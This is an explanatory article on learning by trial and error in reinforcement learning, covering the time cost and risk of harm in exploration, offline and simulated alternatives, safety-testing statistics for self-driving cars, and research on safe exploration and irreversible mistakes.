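# Learning by acting in the world: its cost in time, its risk of harm, and when to learn from others' data instead

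## What learning by acting is, and what the alternatives are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a reward, a number that measures how well things are going but does not specify the right action. In its classical form, the program learns by trial and error: it acts, observes what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go. Games suit the method because a program can play millions of them and lose nothing of value. Elsewhere, attempts take time and some do harm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as fields where collecting data live is expensive, high-stakes or slow. A learner can also use data that other people or systems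 have produced, or practise in a simulator, and the practical problem is how far these can replace acting in the world.

### The basic model

A robot arm might learn to stack drinking glasses by trying to do it. The arm and its control program are the *agent*. At each step the agent observes the *state*, which includes the angles of its joints, whether the gripper is open, and the position of every glass. It then picks one of ten *actions*: move the hand left, right, forward, back, up or down, turn the wrist either way, or open or close the gripper. The agent gets a *reward* of 1 each time a glass comes to rest on the stack, and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a *reset* returns the table to its starting state. Resetting a video game takes no effort, but when the arm breaks glasses, somebody has to sweep up the shards and set out new ones.

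A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Written π(a|s), it gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The right action depends on the state. For example, the gripper should open when the glass already rests on the stack, but opening it half a metre above the table would break the glass.

The standard formal model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the arm got there. (A hairline crack from an earlier knock violates this unless the state includes it.) The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

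r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a glass placed twenty steps from now counts for about 0.82. A broken glass earns 0 in this scheme, the same as an idle step, so the arm loses by it only the chance to stack that glass. An owner who minds more than that has to write the damage into the reward or limit it separately.

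The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. If it did, it could calculate the best policy without touching a glass. For example, a glass released one centimetre above the stack might stay upright 95 times in 100 or only 60, depending on the glass, the rubber on the gripper and the table. Learning makes up for these missing numbers, but it needs a source of information.

### Why a learner explores, and what that risks

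An agent that always repeats whatever has worked best so far can settle on a bad habit very early. Suppose the arm can grip a glass by the rim, which works 60% of the time, or by the base, which works 80% of the time, and it tries each once. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the rim grip works and the base grip fails. The agent's average success rate is then 100% for the rim and 0% for the base. One success keeps the rim's average above zero forever, so the agent never tries the base again. The remedy is *exploration*, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them.

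The simplest common recipe goes by the name ε-greedy. The agent takes its favourite action most of the time, and with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the actions, the favourite included. In the notation of *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with |A| for the number of actions:

- the favoured action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|
- every other action has probability ε/|A|

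If ε is 0.1, the arm acts at random 10% of the time. With ten actions available, it chooses the action it rates highest with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01. When the arm is carrying a glass, one of those others is to let go in mid-air, so it will drop the glass about once in every 100 carrying steps. The chance that it has dropped a glass at least once after n such steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at step 69 and reaches 63% at step 100. By step 1,000, only about 4 arms in 100,000 would never have dropped one.

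As long as ε stays at 0.1, the probability of letting go stays at 1%, even after the arm has learned what letting go does. If an engineer lowers ε to 0.01, the arm drops a glass only once in 1,000 carrying steps on average, but it also tries harmless, potentially useful actions a tenth as often. Reducing the risk by any factor this way slows exploration by the same factor. If the destructive action wrecks the arm itself, learning ends after an average of 100 steps at ε = 0.1.

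Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, took up this danger in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues made "safe exploration" one of five research problems about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They pointed out that common exploration rules either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and so do nothing to avoid danger. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because following a bad plan consistently may do more damage than acting at random.

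The problem was older. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five they discussed, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, credits it to work by Pecka and Svoboda from 2014. In simple cases, engineers could already program a system to avoid known disasters. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few hazards and the designers know them all, which seems unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

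Amodei and colleagues thought that an agent should often be able to predict which actions are dangerous. Somebody who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the extreme case in which the agent has no prior knowledge, called the "Heaven or Hell problem". One of two actions brings unlimited gain and the other unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. Better exploration methods can't solve this problem, because the only way to get the information is to take the action that the agent wants to avoid. Any method meant to guarantee safety during learning therefore assumes some outside knowledge, such as a constraint that a designer has stated exactly, or an action, like stopping, that is always safe.

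### Where experience comes from, and who pays for it

The agent's own actions are the most direct source of information about the particular gripper and glasses it is using, and they can reach situations that nobody has met before. But its mistakes affect the people and property around it. The glass-stacking arm uses up some of the laboratory's budget and a technician's afternoon. A program that learned to choose drug doses this way would put patients at risk, and their condition can't be reset between trials.

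A second source is records of what others did. These include *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a competent person or system doing the task, such as an operator guiding the arm through fifty clean stacks, and ordinary logs of mixed quality. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of such records, without collecting more data during learning (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). A typical entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state.

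A learner that uses recorded data breaks nothing itself, but someone or something chose every action in those data. If a log shows what happens when a gripper holding a glass opens in mid-air, then a glass fell. The data came from earlier trial and error, or at least practice, and whoever was there at the time bore the consequences. The literature calls the rule that chose the actions the *behaviour policy*. According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), it can be anything from random exploration or hand-written rules to expert demonstrations or an earlier trained agent.

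There are still good reasons to think that learning from records takes less time and does less harm than learning by acting. A single recorded breakage can inform any number of robot arms. Much recorded behaviour would also have happened anyway, since doctors treat patients whether or not a program later learns from the files. But a careful operator's log may contain no falling glasses, which leaves the learner with no evidence about what it most needs to avoid.

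In a simulator, a program can learn by acting without breaking real objects. Building the simulator takes labour and computing, and a policy that did well on simulated glasses may still break real ones that are wet. Some simulators are themselves learned. A *world model* is a program trained to predict what follows from an action. Someone had to act to produce its training data, so some of the time and risk involved came before the model was trained. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture many complex situations perfectly.

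### The dispute over experience

Researchers disagree about which source agents should learn from most. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents must come to learn mainly from their own experience, because human data limit what they can achieve. In their view, a program that imitates people cannot discover a theorem or a technology that no person has found, and human data good enough to improve a strong agent are running out. They see a similar limit when human experts supply the rewards. An expert who judges a proposal before anyone has tried it will mark down a good idea that looks odd, and the agent will learn to drop it. They would rather base rewards on the consequences of the agent's actions, so that a health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep.

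Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated some 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They also cite AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Both are strong evidence that a learner's own experience can take it beyond human data. But a failed proof or a lost game of Go uses only some computing time, so neither case shows how to gather experience where failures cause damage. Silver and Sutton say that the game-playing systems never moved from simulation to open-ended reality. They expect this to change now because agents have begun to operate computers through the same interfaces as people and reinforcement learning has started to work on open-ended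 reasoning problems.

The case for learning from fixed data starts with the time and risk involved in acting. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) notes that learning from interaction "can be unsafe and slow", for instance in robotics, and that running a partly trained agent in the physical world is often unsafe. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a sequence of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Minecraft stands in for dangerous or slow settings, though it is neither dangerous nor especially slow itself. The result therefore shows what recorded data can supply, but the danger of acting remains an assumption.

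The two positions overlap. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton grant that experience and human data are "not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience. AlphaProof began with human proofs. The ceiling also applies most clearly to copying. A learner whose records include rewards can do better than copy. If one operator grips well but stacks badly, and another does the reverse, the learner can in principle combine the first operator's grip with the second's stacking. But it can't learn from records alone how well a grip works if neither operator tried that grip or one like it. To find that out, someone has to try the grip, or a simulator has to be right about a case outside its data.

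Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also claim safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or society changes, and it could notice that its behaviour is causing distress and change it. Its reward function can adapt too. If an agent told to make paperclips made too many, signs of human concern could lead to a correction long before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton also claim that the slowness of physical experience naturally limits how fast AI can improve itself, but this depends on how long such learning takes.

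The claims about adaptation and correction have some force, since a fixed system that goes wrong stays wrong. But correcting a reward function "by trial and error", as the two put it, happens after the mistake. It requires that people notice the error while it can still be corrected, which the worst mistakes don't allow. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, meaning agreement between the agent's goals and what people want. A published reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes further and strongly disputes that they know how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. Their own wording is more tentative than the reply suggests, since they offer their adaptive reward as one approach that "may" work, but that is weak support for a safety benefit.

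Some current research takes a position between the two camps. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, hold that agents should keep learning after they leave the simulator but cannot risk catastrophe while doing so. Their agent explores the real environment, and a cautious policy derived from records or a simulator takes over whenever the next action might exceed a limit on harm. They tolerate poor performance during learning but require safety in every episode, starting with the first, a distinction that much of the older theory of exploration leaves out.

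### The order of decisions

When building the glass-stacking arm, a dosing program, or a software agent with access to live systems, it helps to estimate first how long learning by acting would take. This is easy to estimate, and if it would take forty years, there is no need to assess whether it is safe. The next question is which mistakes can be undone. The same error rate can be acceptable in a task where mistakes break replaceable tumblers and unacceptable in one where they injure technicians.

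Then it makes sense to see what recorded data and simulators can supply, because every real attempt they replace avoids the time and risk of harm that attempt would have involved. The remaining real attempts need safeguards, and the right ones depend on the earlier answers. If the damage is small and repairable, a limit on total harm may be enough. If one mistake cannot be undone, a limit on average harm is little use, and each action has to stay within what is known to be safe or go to a supervisor first.

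## Estimating how long learning by acting will take

An engineer can estimate how long learning by acting will take before building the learner. A rough formula is

time ≈ N × (a + r) / M + K × d

where N is the number of attempts the learner needs, a is the length of one attempt, r is the time it takes to reset afterwards, and M is the number of machines working in parallel. The last term covers waiting. Results arrive after a delay d, and K is the number of times the learner must stop and wait for them before it can continue.

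Suppose the glass-stacking arm needs 20,000 attempts. Each attempt lasts 40 seconds, and a technician then takes 20 seconds to set out the glasses again. The result is visible at once, so d is zero. One arm would take 333 hours, or two weeks without a pause. Four arms that share their data would take three and a half days.

When a program learns drug doses by treating patients, waiting for results can take longer than everything else. If the program revises its policy 20 times and must wait three months after each revision to see how patients fared, the waiting alone takes five years. Adding clinics reduces the first term of the formula but doesn't change the second.

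N is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) defines a method's data needs as the smallest amount of data from which it produces a policy above a chosen level of performance. N therefore depends on both the task and the performance the owner requires. An engineer can make a first estimate from published results on a similar task or from a short pilot. If the untrained policy succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If only success earns a reward, the learner gets almost no information about how to improve until then.

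### Sparse rewards and long tasks

A lock with 20 switches, each of which can be up or down, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings, and only one opens it. An agent that tries settings at random will need about a million attempts on average, and one agent in twenty will need more than three million. The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) completed 456 episodes in 6 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that pace, a million attempts take about a year and a half of continuous running. If the robot runs only eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the average rises to nearly seven years.

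An agent that never repeats a setting halves the average time, to about nine months. Better feedback helps far more. The reward here is *sparse*, meaning that it comes only when the lock opens, and a failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong. Suppose the lock had a display that showed how many switches were right before the first wrong one. Each failure would then reveal the correct position of one more switch. The agent would need 11 attempts on average, or about nine minutes, and never more than 21 attempts.

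A single demonstration is even better, because an agent with a recording of someone opening the lock can copy the 20 choices and succeed at its first attempt.

Length matters as much as feedback, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Random trying takes about 13 hours with 10 switches and 1,600 years with 30. A hundred robots would open the 20-switch lock in six days, but they would still need 16 years to open the 30-switch lock.

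Most real tasks are easier to learn than the lock. There are many good ways to stack a glass, and what the arm learns from one grip carries over to similar grips. But the lock is still a useful warning for any task that requires a long run of correct choices before any reward arrives. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a pretrained model that already has some competence at every task, so practice only has to refine existing behaviour.

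### Slow machines and late results

Around 2019, reinforcement learning had many successes in simulators but few in industry. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester attributed this to nine challenges that research settings mostly left out, including safety constraints, unclear reward functions and operators who want explanations. The two most relevant to time were learning from limited samples on the real system and handling long or unknown delays.

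They observed that almost all real systems are slow-moving, fragile or expensive to run. Often only one copy exists, which fixes M at 1 and rules out the common research practice of collecting data from hundreds or thousands of copies. Decisions can be anywhere from an hour to several months apart. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example of delay, since its effects may appear anywhere from hours to months later. Delay can also raise N. If a doctor has changed the dose three times before the patient improves, the record doesn't show which dose helped, and the learner needs data from more patients to find out.

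The 2020 experiments suggest how much practice researchers then considered normal. They trained two leading algorithms on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, for 30,000 episodes per run. At 47 seconds an episode, one run on a physical machine would take 16 days of nonstop operation. The experiments repeated each run five times to average out luck, so training one algorithm on one task there would take nearly three months.

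They also measured how much reward the learner loses while it is learning. This loss is a form of *regret*, the gap between the reward the learner earned and the reward a reference policy would have earned. If a learner takes 1,000 episodes to reach its final level and averages 40% of the best reward until then, it has lost the equivalent of 600 episodes at the best reward. The loss does no harm in a simulator, but a factory would have to make up the missing output.

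Resets and wear are easy to leave out of an estimate. Fang and colleagues name resetting the scene and judging whether an attempt succeeded as the two main obstacles to unattended practice, because both have usually needed a person. Needing a person also limits the hours the machine can run. Wear stops the machine for repairs and also changes how it behaves. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester note that a learner usually can't observe wear on motors and joints directly, so the wear shows up only as the same action giving different results. Data from the arm's first week may then no longer match how its gripper behaves.

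### How much experience simulated learners use

Many of the best-known results in reinforcement learning came from simulators. Silver and Sutton's examples include OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube. More recently, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained Dreamer 3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, without any human data. At 36,000 steps per 30 minutes of game time, that is about 58 days of continuous play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, though they have already played a good deal.

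Training took nine days on one graphics processor, so the simulated world ran more than six times faster than the game's own clock. A physical machine can't speed up time, so it would spend the full 58 days acting. It would also need at least 2,778 resets, which would add nearly ten days at five minutes each.

Agents need much less live experience than they used to. One standard benchmark, a set of Atari video games, allows an agent 200 million frames per game. A newer version allows 400,000, or about two hours of play, which is 500 times fewer, though agents don't reach the same scores with it. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, Dreamer 3 did better after 100 million frames than earlier agents had after a billion. Hafner and colleagues also found that using larger models and training more times on each piece of experience both reduced the amount of interaction needed. Someone whose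 machine acts slowly can therefore spend money on computing to save time on acting.

In results from 2025 and 2026, learners needed even fewer attempts of their own, partly because they could draw on attempts that people and other machines had already made. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without any live play, but it learned from recordings of play. The robot in Fang and colleagues' work improved over a few hundred episodes, but it had the benefit of a pretrained model and human demonstrations.

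### Proving that a failure is rare

Once the arm has learned to stack glasses, its owner may want evidence that it almost never drops one, and gathering that evidence can take longer than the learning did. If the arm fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so observing such a run bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence.

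To show that the arm fails less than once in 10,000 trials, its owner must run 30,000 trials without a failure. At 76 trials an hour, this takes 395 hours, or more than 16 days of continuous running. If the arm fails once, the owner needs about 47,000 trials in total, which take 624 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 trials would take ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same throughout the test. An agent that keeps learning changes its policy, so clean trials of last week's policy are only indirect evidence about this week's. A team that updates its software every week could not complete a 16-day test of any one version.

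The classic application is to self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. They used the exact form of the rule,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars, and had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own since 2009.

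Showing that the cars are safe takes the least driving if they have no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it was 20% lower than that of human drivers. The comparison with human drivers assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The table gives the distances for 95% confidence and the time the same hundred cars would take to drive them.

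| Event, and its human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% better than the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
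| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The test would take 8.8 billion miles because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take even more driving, 215 billion miles or nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes.

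Driverless fleets have since grown, so they cover the miles faster. Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, were covering more than 4 million miles a week by early 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, or about 3 crashes compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. A difference that large takes much less driving to detect than the 20% difference Kalra and Paddock considered.

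This is strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious ones, and the 2013 national rate implies only about three deaths over 271 million miles. The results also apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that these were urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities get no appreciable snow.

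The insurance industry's road safety institute (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million of these miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68% below the human rate overall, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was so small that the difference could easily be chance.

Most importantly, Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had asked what it would take to prove self-driving cars safe before release, but Waymo has a fleet large enough to drive 4 million miles a week only because it went ahead and released its cars.

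### Whether slow experience limits AI progress

Silver and Sutton describe slow experience as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. The brake is real in their example of a new drug, which needs trials that take time however good the AI that designed it. This delay is the K × d term in the formula. More clinics can enrol patients sooner, but if a drug takes six months to show its effect, every round of learning takes at least six months.

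However, slow drug trials delay medicine much more than they delay AI. AI systems improve through better training methods, network designs, data and supporting software, and researchers can test many of these entirely on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such progress could be especially fast because physical manufacturing would not limit it. It also predicts that, soon after AI can do AI research by itself, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Mathematics, where AlphaProof practised against a proof checker, has no physical delay either.

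Experiments on computers still take time. Dreamer 3's Minecraft run took nine days, and a thousand extra researchers would not have made it finish sooner. But a nine-day wait is far less limiting than a six-month one, and faster hardware can shorten it.

Good simulators also reduce delays in physical fields. Silver and Sutton describe an agent that looks for stronger materials and takes its reward from a materials simulator. Someone must eventually make and test the material, but the simulator can replace thousands of other physical tests. Sharing data among many machines also speeds up learning when the machines can make attempts at the same time. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* predicted in 2017 that self-driving cars would learn much faster once they were widespread, and the fall from 12.5 years to 16 months shows how much faster a large fleet can gather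 miles.

The time it takes to act in the world therefore slows progress most where each step has to wait for a slow physical result from the step before. It does little to slow AI research, as Silver and Sutton hoped it would.

Slow feedback also delays the discovery of mistakes, a safety risk that their argument leaves out. If a clinic starts ten patients a week on a dose chosen by a learning program, and the effects take three months to appear, about 130 people will have started on that dose before anyone can see that it was wrong.

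## Judging which mistakes can be undone

If those 130 patients can switch to the right dose and recover, the clinic has lost time and the patients have had some discomfort. If the dose has damaged their kidneys, nothing the program learns afterwards will help them. Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning cover only mistakes the learner can make up for later. Anyone who relies on such a guarantee should first check whether the learner can make up for its mistakes in the task at hand.

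### What the guarantees assume

The usual guarantee is a limit on regret. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, cite a standard result that Jaksch and colleagues proved in 2010 for an algorithm named UCRL2. In a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is at most about

D × S × √(A × T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. This total keeps growing, but more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. With a hundred times as many steps, the limit on the average falls to a tenth.

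D is the *diameter* of the process, which is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. If a technician replaces every broken glass, the arm can get from any state to any other, and D is finite. If nobody does, no policy leads from the broken glass back to a whole one, so D is infinite and the limit on regret guarantees nothing. A process in which every state can be reached from every other is called *communicating*, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is equivalent to having a finite diameter. Theorists still assume this, for instance in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

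Other guarantees assume that someone resets the agent after each episode, so a disaster ruins only one episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to assume away irreversible mistakes. Some definitions of success compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's present state. By that measure, a car that has driven into a river is performing optimally, because no driver could do better from there.

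### Why averages hide disasters

Suppose that each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If a step's score is its chance of avoiding disaster, each step scores 0.9999, and 10,000 steps score 9,999 out of a possible 10,000. The average loss is 0.0001 per step, which looks negligible. But the agent survives only if every step goes well, so the chances multiply:

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent has a 63% chance of disaster over 10,000 steps. To reduce that to 1%, its risk per step would have to be about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take about three million steps without a failure.

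A learner that gets safer over time can have the same problem. If the risk at step t is 1/(100√t), the average risk is about 0.0002 over the first 10,000 steps and 0.00002 over the first million. But the total risk keeps growing, so the chance of surviving falls from 14% at step 10,000 to about two in a billion at step one million. A regret theorist would still call this a success because the average risk falls.

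Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum of the scores with their product, which equals the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They measure regret as the difference between this product for the agent and for a supervisor it can consult. They also require the total difference, not just the average per step, to go to zero as the number of steps grows. This much stricter requirement is the right one when a single failure can't be undone.

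### Paradise or disaster

An agent that knows nothing about an action can't meet such a demand by experimenting. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem from the introduction, for example, an agent faces two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other gives 0 forever. If the agent presses the left button with probability q, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)T if the left button is the good one and qT if the right one is. Whatever q is, one of these is at least T/2, so in the worse case the agent's expected loss is at least half the reward per step, however large T is.

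Refusing to choose doesn't help either. Suppose a third button gives a reward of 0.5 every time and leaves the other two available. An agent that always presses it gets 0.5 less per step than a policy that always presses the good button. So the agent risks a lasting loss whether it takes an untried action or avoids it.

That leaves outside knowledge, such as a safety rule from the designer or advice from a supervisor. In practice, agents usually know something about an action before trying it, since few actions are as unfamiliar as pressing an unmarked button. A robot arm that has broken a wine glass by dropping it has good reason to expect that a dropped tumbler will break too. The designer should be able to say which of this knowledge the agent's safety depends on.

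### Exploring only where there is a way back

One kind of prior knowledge is a rough idea of which moves the agent can reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel built an exploration method on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They point out that a novice pilot of a model helicopter at first flies so low that switching it off would land it safely. Standard exploration methods instead assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

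Their alternative is to let the agent explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return. The user picks a safety level δ, such as 0.98. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

Pr(π_r brings the agent home from S_T) ≥ δ

where S_T is the state the agent is in when its owner recalls it. The recall comes at a random time. The probability also takes in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, which it represents as a *belief*, a probability for each possible set of transition probabilities.

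Simpler definitions fail, and Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three:

- A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. Crossing thin ice once may be an acceptable risk when crossing it every day is not.
- It isn't enough to be sure that some way back exists. If the way back is either up or left, and the agent doesn't know which, it may still get lost.
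- Planning with average probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose a door is either locked for good or always open, with equal probability. On average it opens half the time, so a planner would expect ten tries to succeed 99.9% of the time. The true figure is 50%.

The correct definition is hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must decide whether some choice of true and false for each letter satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". They in effect turn each condition into a row of three stepping stones across a river, where a stone holds only if its part of the condition is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely. It has some chance of getting home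 exactly when at least one combination leaves a sound stone in every row, so a quick way to check for safe policies would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain, and they prove that the resulting estimate is never higher than the true chance of return. The algorithm first finds the best return policy from every state. Then it picks the exploration plan expected to yield the most reward and new information while keeping the chance of return above δ. The stricter condition also rejects some safe plans. In one small test, the algorithm overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

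The constraint changes the order in which an agent explores. In a grid with varying heights, where the agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, an ordinary explorer jumped into a pit and got stuck. The constrained explorer at first avoided a similar drop because it could see no way back. It went down only after looking at more of the map and finding a return path.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using height measurements from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees without slipping, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. Signals from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, which made it impractical to check every move with Earth. The table shows how much each version reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps, and how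 long it took to plan each step.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to average probabilities, the mistake in the door example, also got stuck. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but beyond a certain point, accepting more risk let it see more. A level of 0.70 allows a 30% chance of being stranded, which few owners would accept for a real Mars rover. No plan could meet a level of 1. These results come from one simulated area, so the exact ratios mean little.

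The guarantee has limits. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home, so the 2% risks it allows can add up over a long journey, as in the product above. The guarantee also depends on the belief being right. An agent can also get home after doing permanent damage to something else. If a robot breaks a vase and drives back to its charger, that counts as a safe return unless the designer has made the vase part of the state. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), gives similar guarantees with less computation by expanding outwards from places already known to be safe.

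### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that learns to act optimally wherever it is, without needing such a belief, will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if its world is dangerous.

The goal is *asymptotic optimality*, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The strong form requires that, in every environment a computer could simulate, the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the best it could expect from its present position go to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires this only on average over time. Neither form penalizes past mistakes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent qualifies even if it destroys itself on the first step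 and earns nothing afterwards.

The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only a finite number of times, say five, although it keeps getting the chance. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the sixth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes the sixth try. In the second environment it falls short of the best possible reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every sequence of actions forever.

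One of the things the agent tries will eventually destroy it, unless its opportunities to try dangerous things run out. If destruction has at least some fixed probability ε each time the agent tries a dangerous sequence of actions, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The theorem is therefore that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For the weak form of optimality, the opportunities need only stop coming up regularly. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because in the real world losing that ability usually means losing many others. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which restrict patients' access to pens.

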